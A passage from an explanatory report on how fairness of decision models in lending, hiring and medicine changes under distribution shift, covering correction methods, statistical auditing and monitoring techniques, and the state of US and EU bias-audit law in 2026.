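| 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 82.1% |
| 8% and 45% | 21.6 points | 0.6 points | 80.6% |

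Accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points in the first row and 2.5 in the second.

The score correction contributes little to these results because, like simple recalibration, it doesn't change how people rank within their group. On simulated data, the old model's parity gap was 10.6 points. Changing the cut-offs alone reduced it to 2.3, and the full method reduced it to 2.0. The correction can still help a lender decide what approval rate is sensible. However, equalizing approvals raised the equalized-odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

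If the assumption is wrong, the approval rates can still be equal, but the corrected scores will be misleading. Suppose group B's approval rate fell to 38% because more students applied, and students have short credit histories but repay as often as other applicants. TAP-GPPS would still estimate that only 30% of group B would repay. It would lower all of the group's scores, and a lender that used those scores to set interest rates would overcharge people in group B.

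Group-specific cut-offs can also be unlawful, because two people with identical records can get different decisions based on their race or sex. Giguere and colleagues note that some laws prohibit the use of race or sex in hiring decisions, and US lenders face a similar restriction. Shifty avoids this problem because it needs group labels to test a model but not to run it.

### Two medical models in new settings

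Each of these methods assumes a particular kind of shift. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested which kinds occurred when two medical models moved to new settings.

The researchers begin with a diagram of causes and effects. For skin disease, they assume that age and sex affect which conditions people get, and that all three affect the photographs. They then use conditional independence tests to check whether each of these variables still differs between the old and new settings after allowing for its causes.

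Suppose a condition affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at each of two clinics. Older patients make up 20% of one clinic and 60% of the other, so the overall rates are 14% and 22%. If an analyst weights the data so that younger and older patients count equally at each clinic, both rates become 20%. Age therefore explains the whole difference, and the clinic has no direct effect. If a difference remained, the analyst would conclude that something else about the clinic also mattered.

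When there are many causes, Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict the setting from them and use its output to calculate the weights. They compare the weighted averages in repeated random samples to see whether any remaining difference is larger than chance would explain. Photographs have too many pixels to compare one by one, so they compare the outputs of a model that has processed the photographs. When they ran the test on random halves of the same data, it gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. It also identified the right variables when they created a shift on purpose.

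The dermatology model chose among 26 skin conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured how often the model's top three guesses included the correct condition. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US data and 12.86 in the Colombian data.

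The tests found changes in all three parts of the diagram:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Three conditions were more or less common than age and sex could explain. Among women over 65, for example, the American data had more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data had more actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage.
- The images differed even for patients of similar age and sex with the same condition. For one common type of growth in older women, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

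No standard fairness measure had a guarantee under this combination. The group labels may also have differed slightly in meaning, because clinicians had recorded most patients' sex in the American data, while the Colombian patients reported their own.

The second model predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days, using data from the first 24 hours. All the patients came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Schrouff and colleagues trained the model on patients from general medical and surgical units and tested it on patients from two cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from getting worse predictions than other age groups to getting better ones. An auditor who checked only the size of the largest gap would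 have missed this reversal.

The cardiac patients were older, more of them were men, and they had different illnesses and treatments. After adjusting for these differences, the tests found no direct change in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. Schrouff and colleagues think the reason for admission, which the model didn't have, influenced almost everything else.

They then tried to make the intensive-care model fairer before moving it. They adjusted its predictions to equalize error rates across age groups, using only data from the general units.

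| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | About 7 points | About 7 points |
| After the adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The equalized-odds gap almost disappeared in the general units but rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units. A similar adjustment for demographic parity also failed to carry over. The hospital would have seen almost perfect test results and then treated cardiac patients less fairly than if it had not adjusted the model.

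Another approach keeps only features whose relation to group and outcome stays stable. Schrouff and colleagues found that this would have left no usable features in the intensive-care data. The approach also cannot handle a direct change in the outcome, as in dermatology.

These results are strong evidence that fairness can fail to transfer, but they come from only two models and from changes of place, not time. A single hospital may change less in three years than an American service differs from a Colombian one. The diagrams are also simplified assumptions, and a different one could lead to different conclusions about which changes were direct. The tests can easily miss a real change when there are few patients, so Schrouff and colleagues recommend using them to find problems, not to certify that a variable is stable.

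They also recommend collecting data from the intended setting early and running the model there without letting it influence care. A hospital could then measure fairness on its own patients before the model affects their care, though it would still have to wait for the results because of label delay.

### Have newer methods done better?

Recent tests are more varied, but no method has clearly performed best. Taturyan and colleagues designed STABLE for cases where the groups' future shares are unknown. It trains 30 models on the same data, weighting the data differently for each to simulate different group shares. It then combines the models so that the overall acceptance rate stays close to a chosen target whatever the shares turn out to be.

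In a test that moved models from California to 11 other states, STABLE stayed closer to its target than the standard methods in every state. It was designed to do this, and the result is mostly about the overall acceptance rate. A lender that approves 35% of applicants in every group instead of a planned 30% has missed its target without treating the groups unequally. STABLE achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than two standard methods on the COMPAS data, but on Adult it lost more accuracy than its competitors when they all had to meet strict demographic parity limits.

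The multi-class method described earlier also had mixed results outside California.

Tests on one or two datasets provide limited evidence. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested fairness methods one dataset at a time, usually on COMPAS, Adult or German Credit. It cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, in which results depended on how the data were divided into training and test sets. A small advantage on one shifted dataset may therefore come from how the data were divided rather than from the method.

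*Face4FairShifts* (2025) offers a large collection of face images from visual domains that differ more from one another than those in the other datasets it examined. But its main comparison of five fairness methods combines all the domains, so it doesn't show which method would stay fair when moved from one domain to another.

### Choosing which change to prepare for

The developer has to choose which changes a guarantee covers, and covering a wider range can require more data or weaken the guarantee. In the Shifty example, 400 records were no longer enough when the guarantee allowed for a rural share of 50% instead of 25%. Chen and colleagues' bounds grow with the size of the shift and soon become too large to be useful. The bounds for label shift and covariate shift also can't simply be added together when both shifts happen at once, as in the dermatology data.

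A developer can also choose a range that is wide enough but covers the wrong kind of change. Shifty allows a group to grow but assumes that the makeup of the group stays the same. Before the 2020 census, a range of up to 15% for the multiracial share of the US population would have covered the recorded jump to 10.2%. It would still have offered no guarantee, because much of that jump came from a new way of coding answers, which changed who counted as multiracial.

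## How can an auditor tell that fairness has changed?

An unexpected kind of change can break a fairness guarantee without anyone noticing, so someone has to keep measuring the gap between groups. This is harder than repeating the original audit, because a month or a quarter of data is noisy and some measures require outcomes that can take years to arrive.

### How many people does a comparison need?

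An auditor who wants to compare two selection rates can plan the sample with a standard approximation:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × m × (1 − m) ÷ gap²

Here m is the average of the two rates. The factor 15.7 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rates are equal) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real).

An auditor needs about 390 people per group to distinguish a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%, but about 6,750 per group to distinguish 5% from 4%. Both pairs have an impact ratio of 0.8, but the second gap is one percentage point instead of ten. An employer that rejects nearly all applicants may therefore never have enough of them to test its impact ratio reliably.

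Splitting the data makes this much worse. The next table is for an employer with 390 applicants a year from each of two racial groups. Half of the applicants are women, and they are all spread evenly over the year and over three age bands.

| Comparison between the two racial groups | People per group | Chance of detecting 50% against 40% | Gap below 50% that the test would detect 80% of the time |
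|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 390 | 80% | 10 points |
| One quarter | 98 | 29% | 20 points |
| One quarter, women only | 49 | 17% | 27 points |
| One quarter, women in one age band | 16 | 9% | 44 points |

With quarterly tests, the employer would miss a real ten-point gap about seven times out of ten.

Error rates need even larger samples, because only some people count towards each one. A readmission model's true positive rate, for example, covers only the patients who come back to hospital. If 9% of patients come back, an auditor needs about 4,300 patients per group to find 390 who do.

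The main remedy is to pool data over longer periods, which delays the result, or across more sites. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they already use to exchange health records.

Auditors can also report the smallest gap a test could detect next to every result, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) recommend in *KAISEN*. They point out that "no significant difference" can mean either that there is no gap or that the sample is too small to reveal it. In their simulation of 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as insurance and housing, the size of a characteristic's gap correlated only moderately with how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could detect.

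*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a related remedy: testing against an allowed gap instead of exact equality. If the limit is 5 points, a 95% interval from 1 to 4 points is good evidence that the system complies. An interval from −4 to 14 points doesn't show whether it complies, although a test for exact equality would report no significant difference.

### What if the auditor checks every month?

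Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). Testing all the data collected so far each month, instead of only the new data, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ten such tests give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and an auditor who keeps testing forever is certain to get one.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level among the tests. With twelve tests, each one uses about 0.4%, and telling 50% from 40% takes about 680 people per group each month instead of 390. The auditor also has to decide the number of tests in advance.

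Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor imagines betting against the claim that the system is fair:

1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and takes one decision from each group at a time.
2. Before seeing the two decisions, the auditor chooses a bet between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive bet is on group A doing better, and a negative one is on group B.
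3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + bet × (A's decision − B's decision), counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0.
4. If the wealth ever reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05, the auditor concludes that the system is unfair.

In the full method, the bet starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each pair. In this run, the bet stays at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiply by | Wealth |
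|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Refused | Refused | 1.0 | 1.69 |

Wealth of 1.69 is weak evidence. If the next seven pairs with different decisions all favoured group A, the wealth would reach 28.8 and the auditor would raise the alarm.

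If the approval rates are equal, each bet is as likely to win as to lose, so the expected wealth stays at 1. In a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting wealth by 20. Because that limit holds however long the game lasts, the auditor can check the wealth after every pair and stop at any time.

With true rates of 50% and 40%, the best constant bet is 0.2, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 pairs on average. A real auditor doesn't know the best bet, so they will usually need more pairs.

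The false-alarm guarantee still holds if both groups' approval rates change over time, as long as they stay equal. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and remains, but it may miss one that soon closes. The basic test also can't distinguish a new gap from an old one. An auditor who has already accepted a 5-point gap and wants to know if it has grown needs the version with an allowance. The auditor then plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, subtracts 0.05 from the difference before each bet, and raises the alarm if the wealth in either game reaches 40 times its starting value. The wait depends on how far the gap exceeds the allowance, so a 10-point gap takes at least four times as long to detect as it would with no allowance.

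Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Tests that weren't corrected for repetition were sometimes faster, but only with very high false alarm rates. Corrected tests were usually slower than the betting method. In one experiment, when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected tests sometimes gave more false alarms than they should have.

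Sequential tests remain slow when the gap is close to the limit. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) used another sequential method to test income models against a 5-point limit, with at most 4,000 queries. The audit took about 200 queries on average when the true gap in selection rates was 17 points. At 9 points it took about 2,350, and a quarter of the runs ended without an answer. When the gap was 7.5 points in true positive rates, 80% of runs were inconclusive. In this last case a fixed sample gave the right answer every time, but it used every available record, and the researchers had calculated the true gap from those same records. Their stopping rule also lacks the exact guarantee that the betting method has.

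### Why do many small groups look unequal?

Audits that cover many groups often summarize their results as the gap between the best-served and worst-served group. Chance alone makes this gap large. If a model is 80% accurate for everyone and the auditor tests it on 50 people from each group, the measured gap will average about 6 points with two groups, 17 with ten and 28 with a hundred.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that every summary of this kind they examined overstates the true disparity. This overstatement can easily look like fairness drift when sample sizes differ. Suppose the auditor of the ten groups has a baseline from a year of data, with 600 people per group and an expected gap of about 5 points. In a single month, with 50 people per group, the expected gap is 17 points, so the gap seems to have more than tripled although the model treats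 everyone as before.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average squared standard error

With 50 people per group and 80% accuracy, the squared standard error is 0.0032. If the measured accuracies have a variance of 0.0040, subtracting 0.0032 leaves a corrected variance of 0.0008. Groups then typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points instead of 6.

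Uncertainty intervals need a further correction because analysts often calculate them by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data, which adds more noise. The table shows how often intervals that should contain the true variance 95% of the time did so in simulations with 100 groups.

| Method | All groups truly equal | Groups truly different |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 10–15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 60–68% |
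| Corrected for both layers of noise | 99% | 93–95% |

On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected method showed clear differences in true positive rates between age groups and between racial groups. With the double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. Some of the groups were tiny, and the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data.

The corrected variance describes the overall spread and doesn't identify the worst-off group. Dropping small groups also reduces the noise, but then nobody checks how the model treats those people. The recorded groups also may not be the ones that matter. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to find groups of similar chest X-rays and skin images, and the gaps between these groups were larger than those between the recorded patient groups. An algorithm that searches for the largest gap will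 also find large gaps by chance, so the auditor has to check any group it finds on fresh data.

### Which figures have to wait for outcomes?

An auditor can calculate selection rates and impact ratios the same day a system makes its decisions, but has to wait for outcomes to measure error rates, predictive values and calibration.

An auditor who relies only on the quick measures can miss a large disparity. One model that Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained on the Adult data selected men and women at rates 0.4 percentage points apart, but its true positive rates for them differed by 32 points. An auditor who saw only the model's decisions would have passed it.

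The first outcomes to arrive can be misleading. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes fixed delays, such as a yearly audit cycle, from random ones, and also covers outcomes that never arrive. Loans have random delays that depend on the outcome, because a lender learns of a default when payments stop but of a full repayment only at the end of the loan. Six months into a batch of one-year loans, nearly every known outcome is a default. The faulty COMPAS file, with its extra reoffenders, contained a version of this error.

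The remedy is to compare people after the same length of follow-up and count only those whose follow-up is complete. This can be slow. PATTERN's reviews, for example, come out about five years after release.

A lender could use defaults within six months as an early proxy for eventual defaults. This works if early defaults make up the same share of all defaults in both groups. If 20% of group A and 30% of group B eventually default, but half of group A's defaults and only a third of group B's come in the first six months, both groups will have a six-month default rate of 10% and the lender will miss the gap.

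When a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If an auditor counts only approved applicants, the true positive rate is 100% in every group, because everyone counted who would repay was approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. The imaginary lender from the first example approved 540 good borrowers in group B and refused 340 people. If 60 of those refused are predicted to be good borrowers, group B's true positive rate is 90%. If 160 are, it is 77%. The result therefore depends heavily on predictions about people whose repayment the lender never observed.

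Data on group membership can also arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices. Many patients' race was recorded only after repeated visits, and the delays differed between groups. As a result, checks based on the data available at the time often misstated the rate of a health outcome by 10 percentage points or more at individual practices. Inferring race from names and addresses did not reliably fix this. An auditor can at least avoid false trends by allowing the same amount of time for each quarter's records to be filled in before comparing quarters.

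An auditor can look for trouble without any new outcomes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on old cases to predict where the main model makes large errors. They follow the share of new cases that the second model flags, and raise an alarm when that share rises too far. The second model can be fairly crude. In their tests on data about house prices, bike rentals, credit and health, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the main model's errors, but it caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

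An auditor could run this method separately for each group, but it can't detect pure concept shift. The second model uses only features, so it flags the same people as before and the alarm doesn't go off. Any method that uses only features and predictions has this limit, so an auditor needs at least some recent outcomes from every group.

### What do drift detectors detect?

Many commercial monitoring tools compare this week's features with an older reference. A common measure in credit is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts people into bins and adds up, over all bins,

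(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

In the earlier court example, the shares of defendants with low, middle and high scores went from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 50% and 20%. The PSI for this shift is 0.204, just above the usual alarm level of 0.2, even though the false positive rate nearly doubled.

The PSI is unreliable for small batches. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on the Adult data with no drift.

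| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days with a false Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. When Singh changed people's ages, it also detected up to 90% of the days with real drift. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely gave false alarms but detected almost none of the real changes. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the paper's detailed tables are the same with and without it.

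Whether a detector notices a change also depends on the reference it compares new data with. Some detectors keep a fixed reference and others use a sliding one, as Motta, Li and colleagues note in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*. A detector that compares each month with the month before could easily miss a gap that grows by half a point a month, even though the gap would widen by 6 points in a year. Detecting such slow changes is still an open problem, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

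Other detectors track the model's performance, usually its overall accuracy, which can hide a change in a small group. If group B makes up 10% of cases and its accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 84%. Detecting that drop takes about 20,600 cases from before the change and as many from after. Testing group B directly takes about 250 of its members from each period, or about 2,500 cases per period across all groups. If accuracy for everyone else rises by 1.1 points in the meantime, overall accuracy won't change.

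The solution is to monitor the gap itself. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

new sum = old sum + this period's gap − normal gap − a small allowance

Each period, the auditor subtracts the normal gap and a small allowance from the measured gap, then adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it is reset to zero. Suppose the normal gap is 0.22, the allowance is 0.005 and the alarm level is 0.29. If the gap rises to 0.30 when the sum is at zero, each period adds 0.075, and the sum passes the alarm level in the fourth period.

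Roy and colleagues applied this method to gaps in error rates between simulated patients with different insurance. They introduced a shift in each of 48 runs and counted 1,200 patients as one period. The average delays in the table exclude shifts the detector missed.

| Alarm level | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay | False alarms before the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 1.5 periods (about 1,800 patients) | 59 |
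| Middle | 40 | 2.5 periods (about 3,000 patients) | 27 |
| High | 38 | 2.9 periods (about 3,400 patients) | 11 |

The results behind these averages differed greatly between the three simulated populations. At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. An alarm level that suits one hospital may therefore work badly at another, although three synthetic populations can't show how often this happens.

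*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* also tested CUSUM on simulated shifts, using 21 combinations of model and dataset that researchers had adjusted for fairness. The monitor flagged nine almost at once, because the adjustment had never brought the gap below the limit of 0.1. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the shift and never flagged the other seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13, but not for long enough to trigger the alarm.

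There is much less evidence from live systems, and the monthly figures for Vanderbilt's two models don't compare groups. Davis and colleagues, who followed those models, warn that a simple ratio of actual to predicted cases can hide errors at particular levels of risk. They also warn that clinicians may notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects the problem.

### Where did the change come from?

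An alarm doesn't identify its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. The easiest cause to check for is a change to the model. An auditor can run the same set of old applications through the live system every month. If the decisions change by more than the system's normal randomness, someone has changed the model or its threshold.

If those decisions stay the same, the auditor next separates the effect of changes in the mix of people from the effect of other changes. In this example, a model's error rate in group B has risen from 14% to 22%, while group A's has stayed at 14%.

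| Group B | Routine cases | Complex cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% of cases, 10% wrong | 20% of cases, 30% wrong | 14% |
| New mix, old error rates | 60% of cases, 10% wrong | 40% of cases, 30% wrong | 18% |
| Now | 60% of cases, 10% wrong | 40% of cases, 40% wrong | 22% |

The mix accounts for 4 points of the new gap, and a change in how complex cases turn out accounts for the other 4. The split depends partly on the order of the steps. If the auditor changed the error rates before the mix, the error rates would account for 2 points and the mix for 6.

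To check whether only the base rate has changed, the auditor can compare this year's defaulters with last year's, and this year's repayers with last year's. If each group resembles its counterpart from last year and only the proportions have changed, label shift is the likely explanation. If people with the same features now default at a different rate and the change in the base rate doesn't explain it, concept shift is more likely.

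Real data have too many features to check with hand-made tables. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that automates the search for affected groups. The user chooses the smallest group worth checking and the smallest drop in performance that matters. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group for which performance seems to have dropped by at least that much, then uses the rest to test whether the drop is real. It tests separately for drops due to a change in the mix of people and drops due to a change in the relation between features and outcome. If it finds a drop, it looks for a few features that could explain it.

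Researchers tested SHIFT on a readmission model that had moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as a likely cause of both kinds of change. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this difference, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop in accuracy from the change in mix.

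SHIFT's explanations identify possible causes that an auditor still needs to investigate. It lists a feature when the test fails to rule it out, so a small sample can produce a long list. Even with 8,000 simulated records from each setting, SHIFT detected a harmful change in the relation between features and outcome only 56% of the time, compared with 94% for a harmful change in the mix.

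## Can a legal limit on bias hold as the population changes?

A company that discovers a change in fairness may have no legal duty to correct it, and many companies have no duty to look for such changes. Several laws and settlements require bias checks, but as Liu points out, they require them on a fixed schedule or when the system changes. None requires a new audit when the market or the population changes.

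| Law or settlement | What someone must check | When | Numeric limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratios of hiring and promotion tools | Within the year before any use | None |
| EU AI Act | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Before first use and after a substantial modification, with monitoring in between | None |
| Colorado's 2024 act, replaced before it took effect | Risk of discrimination, in an impact assessment | At deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
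| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No impact assessment | Never | None |
| Meta settlement, 2022 | Who sees housing ads | Every four months, until June 2026 | Yes |
| SafeRent settlement, 2024 | Any new score for rental applicants | Once, before use | None |

The EU law comes closest to covering a change in the population. Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Suppose a bank's credit model passes its first assessment and a recession follows. Nobody has modified the model, so Article 43(4) doesn't apply. The provider's monitoring should detect the change, but as Liu notes, the Act doesn't specify what should trigger a review.

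These duties have not begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Colorado has moved away from repeated testing. SB 26-189 repeals the 2024 provisions and reenacts them with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the risk-management programs (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). It also drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and relies on notices to consumers and explanations of unfavourable decisions. Companies no longer have to report to the attorney general, according to EPIC,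 a privacy group critical of the change, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. A pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the start date (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

The Meta settlement had the only numeric limit. It compared the people who saw a housing ad with the people eligible to see it. In January 2023, the US government announced targets that covered most housing ads. The difference had to be 10% or less for about 92% of those ads by sex, and for 81% by estimated race. This limit adjusts to the population because Meta compares each ad with its own eligible audience. If Hispanic people become a larger share of that audience, they have to become a larger share of the viewers too. But the comparison can't reveal a skew in the eligible audience, and the race estimates can go out of date.

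### New York's yearly audit

New York City's law covers tools that substantially help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, require an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its official answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that no result obliges an employer to do anything. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Gibson Dunn (2023) gives the penalties as $375 to $1,500 per violation.

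A yearly audit can use more than one year of data. The city doesn't specify a period, and in one of its own examples an employer uses three years of records. Suppose a tool recommended 50% of men and 50% of women for two years, and then 50% of men and 38% of women in the third. The ratio for the latest year is 0.76. If the numbers of applicants were the same each year, the tool recommended 46% of women over all three years, so the published ratio is 0.92.

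For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is about 0.66. In a weak job market, when more people apply for each post, an employer will usually raise its cut-off, and the ratio of interview rates will fall while the audited ratio stays the same.

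Few employers seem to comply with the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits. A missing audit is hard to interpret, because the law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other criterion, overrules other conclusions or is the only thing considered, and employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to a vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

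The law's group categories may soon need a new definition too. New York's rules define them as the categories that employers must report on a federal form, the EEO-1. In July 2026, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law proposed abolishing that requirement (EEOC, 2026). If it does, New York's definition will refer to categories that no employer has to report, and the city will probably have to write its own.

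### Federal law on disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. It is part of Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. Under the traditional approach, a worker must first show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

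The federal government has largely turned against this theory. A 2025 executive order put it under scrutiny, and on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Justice Department announced that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News, lists three limits that the opinion would place on such claims:

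- An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that external factors or other practices did not.
- The worker would have to identify an alternative that is less problematic and equally effective for the employer.

Other agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department stopped treating unintended harm to a group of students as discrimination. On 31 July 2026, the government's personnel office removed from its regulations references to the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In *OPM Removes Uniform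 Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this to have little practical effect on private employers.

The EEOC plans to rescind its own version of those guidelines. National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the plan was under review at the White House.

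Title VII is still in force. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and its opinions don't bind courts, so workers can still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that stopped testing its tools because federal agencies had lost interest could still face a private lawsuit over the results.

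### The four-fifths rule and chance

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the EEOC, adopted in 1978. The rule was rough from the start, because under the guidelines a ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact, and a ratio below it may not if the numbers are small.

A difference has practical significance if it is large enough to matter, which the 0.8 line is meant to capture. It has statistical significance if chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but chance could easily explain it. If a large platform selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, chance is a very poor explanation, but the ratio is 0.98. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow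 the usual practice of requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a test statistic of at least 1.96:

z = (higher selection rate − lower selection rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes.

Even a fairly large audit can give the wrong answer about whether an employer meets the legal limit. The table shows the chance of this for two employers. One has true selection rates of 50% and 43%, a ratio of 0.86, and the other has true rates of 50% and 37%, a ratio of 0.74.

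| People per group | True ratio 0.86, measured below 0.8 | True ratio 0.74, measured at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 32% |
| 300 | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 7% |
| 3,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 300 people per group, about one audit in five gives the wrong answer for either employer. Requiring statistical significance would do almost nothing to protect the first employer at this sample size, because the test only checks whether the two rates could be equal, and the true rates differ by seven points. Nearly every measured ratio below 0.8 will therefore also be significant. But with 100 people per group, the requirement would cut the first employer's risk of a wrong answer from 32% to about 17%.

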